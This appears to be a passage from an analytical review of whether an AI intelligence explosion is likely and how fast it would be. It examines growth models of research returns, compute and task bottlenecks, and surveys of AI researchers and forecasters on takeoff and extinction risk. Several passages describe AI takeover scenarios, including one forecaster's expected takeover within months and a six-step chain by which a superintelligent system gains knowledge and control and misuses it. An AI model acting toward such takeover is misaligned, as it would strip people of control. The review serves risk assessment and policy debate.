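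Suppose an argument for safety puts the risk at 10^-9, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case you would put the risk at 1 per cent. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10^-5, which is ten thousand times the argument's own estimate. Because nearly all the risk now comes from a possible mistake, a more precise calculation that lowered the 10^-9 to 10^-12 would make no practical difference. A second, independent argument for safety might lower the total risk substantially.

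Serious mistakes happen even in careful work. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 produced an explosion of 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The same reasoning limits how confidently anyone can dismiss an intelligence explosion. Suppose a critic has an argument that runaway progress is impossible because each advance in AI must take so much more research than the last. If she is 95 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and without it would put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent, she can't consistently put it below 0.5 per cent. To reach one in a billion, she would need several independent arguments, each nearly certain, or a very low starting estimate.

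The estimated risk depends heavily on the prior. If the argument for the collider's safety fails, you fall back on whatever you would have believed without it. With a fallback of one in a million instead of 1 per cent, the possibility of a flaw adds only one in a billion, and the total risk is about two in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show that an argument can't make a probability much lower than its own reliability allows, but they don't show that the probability was high to begin with.

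The mugger can also appeal to human fallibility. In *Pascal's Muggle* he asks whether Yudkowsky could really make 3^^^3 statements and get only about one wrong. Yudkowsky says he couldn't, but still refuses to pay. His fallibility means he will be wrong about some things, but it can't raise the probability of every claim, because the probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 1. If fallibility guaranteed every story at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, there could be at most 1,000 incompatible stories, and a mugger could easily invent more.

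A claim therefore has to meet some condition before you need to worry that you are overconfident in rejecting it. Yudkowsky doesn't specify the condition, but a reasonable one is that the claim has a mechanism people can model and that some observations would count against it. The mugger's claim to magic powers meets neither requirement. Good proposed a mechanism for an intelligence explosion, and Solomonoff's version shows what would stop it. That is enough to rule out casually assigning an intelligence explosion a probability of one in a billion, but not to settle whether the probability should be 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

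The chance of error gives less guidance about a $1,000 donation. Matthews's figure of 10^-17 could be too low, but the reasoning behind it could also be wrong in a way that means the money does harm, for instance by speeding up the research it was supposed to make safer. The formula gives no way to tell which mistake is more likely.

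## What growth models say about how likely and how fast an explosion would be

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so we can't estimate how likely one is from past cases. Economists have instead built models using past accelerations in economic growth and estimates of how much extra work each improvement in software takes. These models don't settle whether an explosion would happen, mainly because the answer depends on one number, and estimates of that number are close to the threshold between an explosion and no explosion.

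### What past accelerations support

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, far faster than it did in the Middle Ages. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE, when about four million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year and the world produced $1.6 billion. By 2019 it produced $74 trillion. On average, output doubled faster as the economy grew, whereas under exponential growth it would have doubled at regular intervals. A simple curve with this accelerating pattern fits the whole record well and reaches infinity in 2047.

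Roodman hoped that adding randomness would soften this result, since history includes plagues and world wars. He simulated thousands of alternative histories, but the median date of the explosion was still 2047, give or take 16 years, and the calculated chance that output never explodes was 1 in 10^69. That figure accounts for random events but takes the fitted model as given, and Roodman himself calls the future the model predicts impossible. As with the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, nearly all the doubt is about whether the model is right.

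There are signs that the curve is wrong. Roodman tested it by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low. The curve also implies growth of 6 or 7 per cent a year around 2020, but actual output, which doubled in 19 years, grew by only 3.7 per cent a year. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar projection for population and predicted, half in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

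The usual explanation for the long acceleration in economic growth is that more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. The last step failed in the twentieth century, when richer families began having fewer children. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into computers that do research without waiting twenty years for each researcher to grow up. The result could be explosive growth, which he defined as world output increasing by more than 30 per cent a year. History supports his argument only to the extent that machines can replace people in research and production.

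There are also very few past accelerations. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another event by adding one to the number of past events and dividing by the number of trials plus two. If we treat each century as a trial and the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the only accelerations in 120 centuries, the rule gives about a 2.5 per cent chance of another this century. If we count from the origin of our species, 2,000 centuries ago, it gives 0.15 per cent. Both figures are far above 10^-17, but the choice of starting date changes the answer by a factor of more than ten. Both revolutions also took generations, so they are poor evidence about an acceleration that might take months.

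### When better software speeds up research

A software intelligence explosion would involve a much tighter loop, with no new people or factories in it. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and let R be the research effort that goes into raising it. Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

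growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. Growth therefore slows if the number of researchers stays the same, and R has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets those chips run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A, and adjusting the constant, gives

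growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. They can estimate r from history because, under steady growth, it equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research input makes software four times as efficient. The same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner.

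If λ is 1 and r is 2, then β is 0.5 and the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each time A doubles, growth becomes 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. Infinitely many doublings together take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. If r is 0.5 instead, β is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table gives the results for several values of r, assuming that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain.

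| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 510 years | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 20.5 months |

Solomonoff's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the case where β is zero and ideas never get harder to find.

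The last column describes the equation and is not a forecast. No program can do unlimited work on a finite number of chips, so efficiency must eventually reach a limit, and the series ends there. If that limit is a thousand or a million times the starting efficiency, the explosion could still change a great deal before it stops.

The speed depends on λ as well as r. If r is 2 and λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 6.3 times as long as the first.

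### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of r. Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for chess programs (range 0.53 to 1.12). Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2, based on computer vision (range 0.4 to 3.6). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). On the assumptions behind the table, a thousandfold gain would take about ten years if r were 0.83 and about 21 months if it were 1.89. It is hard to narrow the estimates using historical data because AI companies were adding chips and researchers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much progress came from each.

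Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, combine r with how much research speeds up when AI systems take over all of it, and how far software could improve after that before reaching its limits. They guess that if AI has already automated AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

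The estimate of the distance to the limits is especially speculative. It is based on interviews about how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. In a later discussion, one author agreed it was fair to say that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that the simulation should have given more probability to very dramatic explosions.

Tadepalli objects to another assumption of the standard model, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. AI progress can increase the share of tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, or the amount of work the same chips can do on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. Each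 has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both values to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, research is eventually limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli's central estimate of r for efficiency is barely high enough. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. His estimate for capability is 3.45, which exceeds the level needed by more. He calculates it from the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to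 software, and estimates that each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

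Tadepalli measures staff growth largely since late 2022, but his main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025. If efficiency grew only about 6 or 7 per cent more slowly than he estimates, r would fall to 1 and his central case would no longer be an explosion.

### The time each cycle takes

The standard equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped with the next. But developers have to train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters a great deal.

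If the generation time can never fall below one month, at most twelve cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity in a finite time, however quickly the gains grow. That would take infinitely many cycles, so their lengths would have to shrink fast enough to have a finite total. Cycles of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, but the total for cycles of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on grows without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

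This rules out a literal infinity, but progress could still be extremely fast. If each one-month cycle made software 50 per cent better, it would be about 130 times better after a year. Ord expects growth to speed up at first as AI shortens the cycles, and then to continue at a fast but constant rate once they can't get any shorter. Progress would level off later, as software approached its limits.

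Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much delays matter. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. Because the reaction depended on these delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a ratio of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, the time it takes to train a new model could affect the speed of a takeoff as much as the value of r does.

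### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of rapidly self-improving AI rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported. He disputes an argument from Bostrom, who suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If constant human effort could achieve that, an AI that took over the work, and did more of it as it improved, would progress faster and faster. Thorstad replies, in Harris's summary, that over the last fifty years each improvement in hardware has brought smaller gains in intelligence, so progress has been getting harder.

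This is a good objection to Bostrom's version, which in effect sets β to zero, but the newer models already include diminishing returns. They still allow an explosion if β is positive but smaller than λ. Chip research is not AI research, but it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without r falling below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while density doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of roughly 5.

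How steep the diminishing returns look also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, even though computers have become exponentially faster. But as Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and by that measure the programs have improved exponentially.

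Returns could still be too low for an explosion. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and even a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann isn't worth building. He argues against this by pointing out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, and it is also weak evidence about software engineering.

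Thorstad's demand for evidence therefore still applies to the models that include diminishing returns. Some past software gains came from steps that researchers can take only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If those steps were the easy ones, estimates of r based on past progress may be too high for the period when an explosion would have to happen.

### Too few chips for experiments

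AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues describe several shortages that could weaken the feedback loop, including human labour, chips for experiments and chips for training new systems. If every experiment already has to wait for a free chip, adding a million AI researchers may only lengthen the wait.

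Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate how well extra thinking can replace computing power in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra computing power, just as extra drivers deliver nothing without extra lorries. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead on existing chips. But when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, the elasticity fell to about zero.

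The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to keep growing along with the biggest models. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments of a given size, and better researchers may need fewer of them, but this helps much less if the required size keeps rising. If the number of useful experiments couldn't rise at all, research effort would stay constant and progress would slow. With β at 0.5, for instance, each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last.

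Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity better. Until someone has good evidence on this, it is a serious reason for doubt. Tadepalli's simulations leave it out because his model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips their experiments need.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Even with unlimited chips, the tasks that only people can do could limit the speed of research. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the tasks in AI research, and every task is essential. If all the human researchers move to the remaining tenth, they can do it ten times as fast, so research as a whole can be at most ten times as fast as before. At Tadepalli's central estimate, extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another, and the limit is about 370 times.

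Both limits rise as AI takes over more tasks. Even if every task is essential, the limit goes from ten to 100 when AI can do 99 per cent of them. So the tasks left to people can prevent an explosion only if their share stops shrinking, or shrinks too slowly to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research.

In Tadepalli's calculation it shrinks easily fast enough, but this depends on two strong assumptions. He estimates how work divides between short and long tasks from just 96 tasks that METR timed, and he assumes that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for AI. Deciding which research direction to pursue might take an experienced scientist an afternoon and still be harder for an AI than a month of programming. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but we can't infer from that whether it will be able to do the last few tasks.

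Research that fails the r > 1 test for an explosion could still become fast enough to pose many of the same dangers. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

### Whether an explosion would be fast or catastrophic

Growth that technically counts as an explosion can also be too slow to deserve the name. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes 4.1 years when r is 1.07, compared with five years if there were no acceleration. Tadepalli's 49 per cent includes cases like this, because he counts any draw in which both returns are above 1. The lower of the two returns is above 2.21 in only 2.5 per cent of his draws. Whether an explosion would be too fast for institutions to react also depends on the length of the first doubling, the generation time and the distance to the limits of software.

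More efficient software is not necessarily more intelligent. Ord says the models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", since they predict a rapidly growing number of AI workers. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and any number of such workers may not excel at tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. But the workers could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, so Ord suggests that these models may give something like a lower bound.

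A catastrophe requires more than fast progress in software. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) sets out a chain of six conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent system has to exist. It must know enough to cause a disaster or be able to learn it quickly, and it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over things in the world. The knowledge and control together must give it enough power to cause a catastrophe, and the system or its users must then quickly misuse that power.

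Luuk argues that learning is often the slow step, because physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In his simulations, even an agent that always chose the best available experiment took 902 units of time to make every possible discovery in a physical field. It took 9.4 units in a digital field, where each test was 100 times as fast. An agent nine times as likely as another to deliberately pick the best experiment was never more than nine times as fast overall.

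This ceiling follows from how Luuk set up the simulations. Intelligence affects which experiment the agent chooses but never lets it invent a quicker test or learn more from the same result. The argument is also much weaker for purely digital fields, as Luuk acknowledges, and most AI research is digital. So it gives more reason to doubt that a superintelligence could quickly develop advanced nanotechnology than that software could improve quickly.

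Multiplying the probabilities of Luuk's conditions would not give the total risk. If each of five conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance, the product would be about 3 per cent, but this would leave out every catastrophe that took months or years. A fast takeoff might also turn out well. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to improve itself very quickly, says the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

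### What 49 per cent of the simulations means

The 49 per cent is the share of input combinations that produce an explosion in Tadepalli's model, when the inputs come from ranges he chose. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and different ranges would give a different share. The probability also depends on how likely the model is to be right and how likely an explosion would be if it were wrong. If you give the model an even chance of being right, and would otherwise put the probability of an explosion at 10 per cent, your overall probability is about 30 per cent.

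More data would help but might not settle the question. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because returns that are high now may fall later, and low returns may recover. An r measured above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion. But it will be very hard to tell whether the true value is above 1, because it may be close to 1 and the measurements are so rough.

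A sceptic can reasonably reach a figure much lower than 30 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion, but otherwise accepts the simulations, should put the probability of an explosion at about 2.5 per cent. If they also think only a fifth of explosions would be fast, and only a tenth of the fast ones would end in disaster, the chance of disaster from a fast explosion is about 1 in 2,000. To put the probability of an explosion itself below one in a million, they would have to be almost certain that the shortage would prevent one, and Whitfill and Wu's two models can't justify that certainty because they conflict.

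## What surveys and forecasts say, and how far to trust them

Because the growth models conflict, much of the public debate relies on what AI researchers and professional forecasters believe. Their typical probability estimates are far higher than the tiny probabilities involved in a Pascal's mugging. But the estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked, and nobody can yet check them against outcomes.

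### What AI researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the third survey, from October 2023. The researchers contacted people who had published the previous year in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to take part. They received replies from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of those with working addresses.

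Some survey respondents read a short argument for an intelligence explosion. It was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five probability bands for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer among the 299 people who responded was the middle band, 41 to 60 per cent, as it had been in 2016 and 2022.

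That median hides a lot of disagreement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full results for 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The top three bands contain almost exactly half the answers, so a few more sceptics would have moved the median down a band. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that the combined share of those three bands had grown only slightly, from 51 to 54 per cent (not adjusted for rounding). The lowest band is very wide. Someone who thinks the chance is one in six gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is one in a sextillion, so we can say only that at most about a quarter of the respondents considered the chance minute.

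These answers don't estimate how likely the event is. The argument begins with "if", so a researcher who thinks AI will never do most research can still call it correct. It also says only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect.

Two other questions are more relevant to a fast takeoff. Both asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after 30. Most respondents therefore expected large changes to come more slowly than in a fast takeoff, but did not rule one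 out.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller and more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 26 per cent thought that AI could already help build a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human help. Another 21 per cent expected this within two years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. This definition sets no minimum speed-up from one version to the next, so respondents who think the loop already exists may still expect it to run slowly.

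### Arrival dates are a different forecast

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

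Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved 14 years closer, while the answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. When human-level AI will arrive and how fast AI will improve afterwards are separate questions. You could expect it in 2030, followed by decades of gradual improvement, or in 2060, followed by a takeoff lasting months.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of experts (AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists) and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of the superforecasters got that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform even very good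 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The Institute had earlier asked the same panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario for AI fitted best. The answer was 23 per cent, which the Institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario by 2030. But a panelist who is sure that 23 in every 100 colleagues will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 per cent chance that all of them will. The Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out, as a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. The result also doesn't measure takeoff speed, because the scenario describes what AI can do by a certain date rather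 than how fast it improves after reaching human level.

Some well-known forecasters expect superintelligent AI to arrive soon and takeoff to be fast. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, of very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Thezvi put the chance of a superintelligence that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and worried that others were treating it as the baseline. These forecasters follow the subject closely and publish their predictions, so we can't infer from their views what a typical researcher thinks.

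### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

In late 2022 the Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating existential risks and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

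The two groups probably weren't disagreeing mainly about when powerful AI would arrive, since in the 2026 panel, at least, the superforecasters expected it slightly sooner. Superforecasters have a measured record and tend to do better than specialists on geopolitical questions, so people often trust them more. But that record doesn't cover any technology that replaced human labour or escaped human control.

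AI researchers gave higher figures in the December 2024 survey, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. The survey's question was broader than the tournament's, since it also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power and set no deadline.

### How the question changes the answer

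Different respondents to the 2023 survey saw different wordings of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent among those asked about "future AI advances" as the cause, and 10 per cent among those asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first.

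Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who named the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. The date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the survey asked about automating every occupation rather than every task, although the two sound much the same.

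The effect can be far larger for rare events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

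Neither a survey that reports 5 per cent nor one that reports one in 20 million can therefore settle by itself whether the risk is minute. Some respondents in the first may mean little more than "unlikely but possible", and the examples may have pulled down the answers in the second. AI researchers may be less easily swayed than college graduates, and those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher figures. But nobody has shown how much researchers' answers would change under the same test.

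People who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano considered a case where they were three times as likely to reply. The share of all researchers who see at least a 10 per cent risk would then be about 20 per cent instead of the reported 40. If people who put the risk above 1 per cent were three times as likely to answer the December 2024 survey as those who put it below, correcting for this would lower the median from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even after such a large correction, a 1 per cent risk is not Pascalian. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitations vague to avoid this bias, and they found no large bias when they looked for it.

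### The case against using these numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should give no weight to estimates of existential risk from AI. The disagreement in a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts makes this view appealing. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and some said that too little is known to give a figure.

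An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. If it picks a somewhat different group of drivers, the estimate might change by 20 per cent. Extinction by AI has no comparable group of past cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people can build a superintelligence or keep control of one.

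A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from physics and thousands of observed small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for technological progress and politics. The growth models are an attempt at one, but they cover only how fast software improves.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think cannot help with rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the second scores only slightly worse. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate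 that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. Both scores are standard ways of grading forecasts.

This is a strong argument against relying on a figure like 0.38 per cent, but it weakens quickly as the probability rises. By the same formula, about 10,000 forecasts would be enough for the logarithmic score to expose a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent. But someone could be accurate about everything else and still overestimate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

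They also mention Pascal's wager, but they don't claim that the risk is minute. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk would justify drastic measures, so they want better evidence for that figure than somebody's hunch. Szabo made the same complaint about say-so, and they add reasons to think that no forecaster can answer it.

### Replies

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets people check later who was right. This is a good reason to forecast AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It doesn't apply to forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

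A reader of their essay made a more damaging objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger if the risk is so uncertain. A decision to do nothing can also imply a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs as much as losing 1,000 lives and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the measure because its costs exceed its benefits is acting as if the risk is lower.

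Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is more about politics than probability. They think that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their figures first. This may be a good rule for a ban on publishing AI models, but it is much less relevant to paying for research, and it is not a reason to believe that the risk is low. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

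It is unclear what these forecasters assumed people would do about the risk from AI. Some may have given a low risk because they expect governments to control AI, in which case their forecasts are no argument against controls. Similarly, if we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but that would not be a reason to cancel the deflection programme.

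In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept much of the criticism but still find a use for forecasts. The report's text was mostly written by language models under researchers' direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They recommend using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its odds. They also warn that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a government judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

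### Which way forecasters have been wrong

Forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too slow than too fast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. The date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey since the first. A single revision may just be a response to news, but if forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they were probably underestimating progress.

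*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The latest AI Impacts date, 2042, falls in the same range. Researchers may partly have returned to an older view, although the samples were different.

Short-range forecasts can be checked. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, far earlier than the dates in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey was meant to help track a scenario in which automating AI research causes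 a surge in capabilities. The benchmark results suggest that people who predict early dates are not simply exaggerating, but these results don't test the surge, because forecasts about what happens after human-level AI can't be checked yet.

### Whether any group's estimate is small enough

| Group | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% |
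| AI researchers, 2023 | Dramatically faster technological progress within two years of human-level AI | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI vastly better than people within two years of human-level AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The lowest of these medians is about 1 in 260, well above the 1 in 10,000 that some writers suggest as the point where a risk becomes Pascalian. That figure covers any extinction caused by AI, including slow ones that involve no intelligence explosion. A typical superforecaster would put the chance of extinction through an explosion below 1 in 10,000 only if they thought an explosion played a part in fewer than 1 in 38 of those cases.

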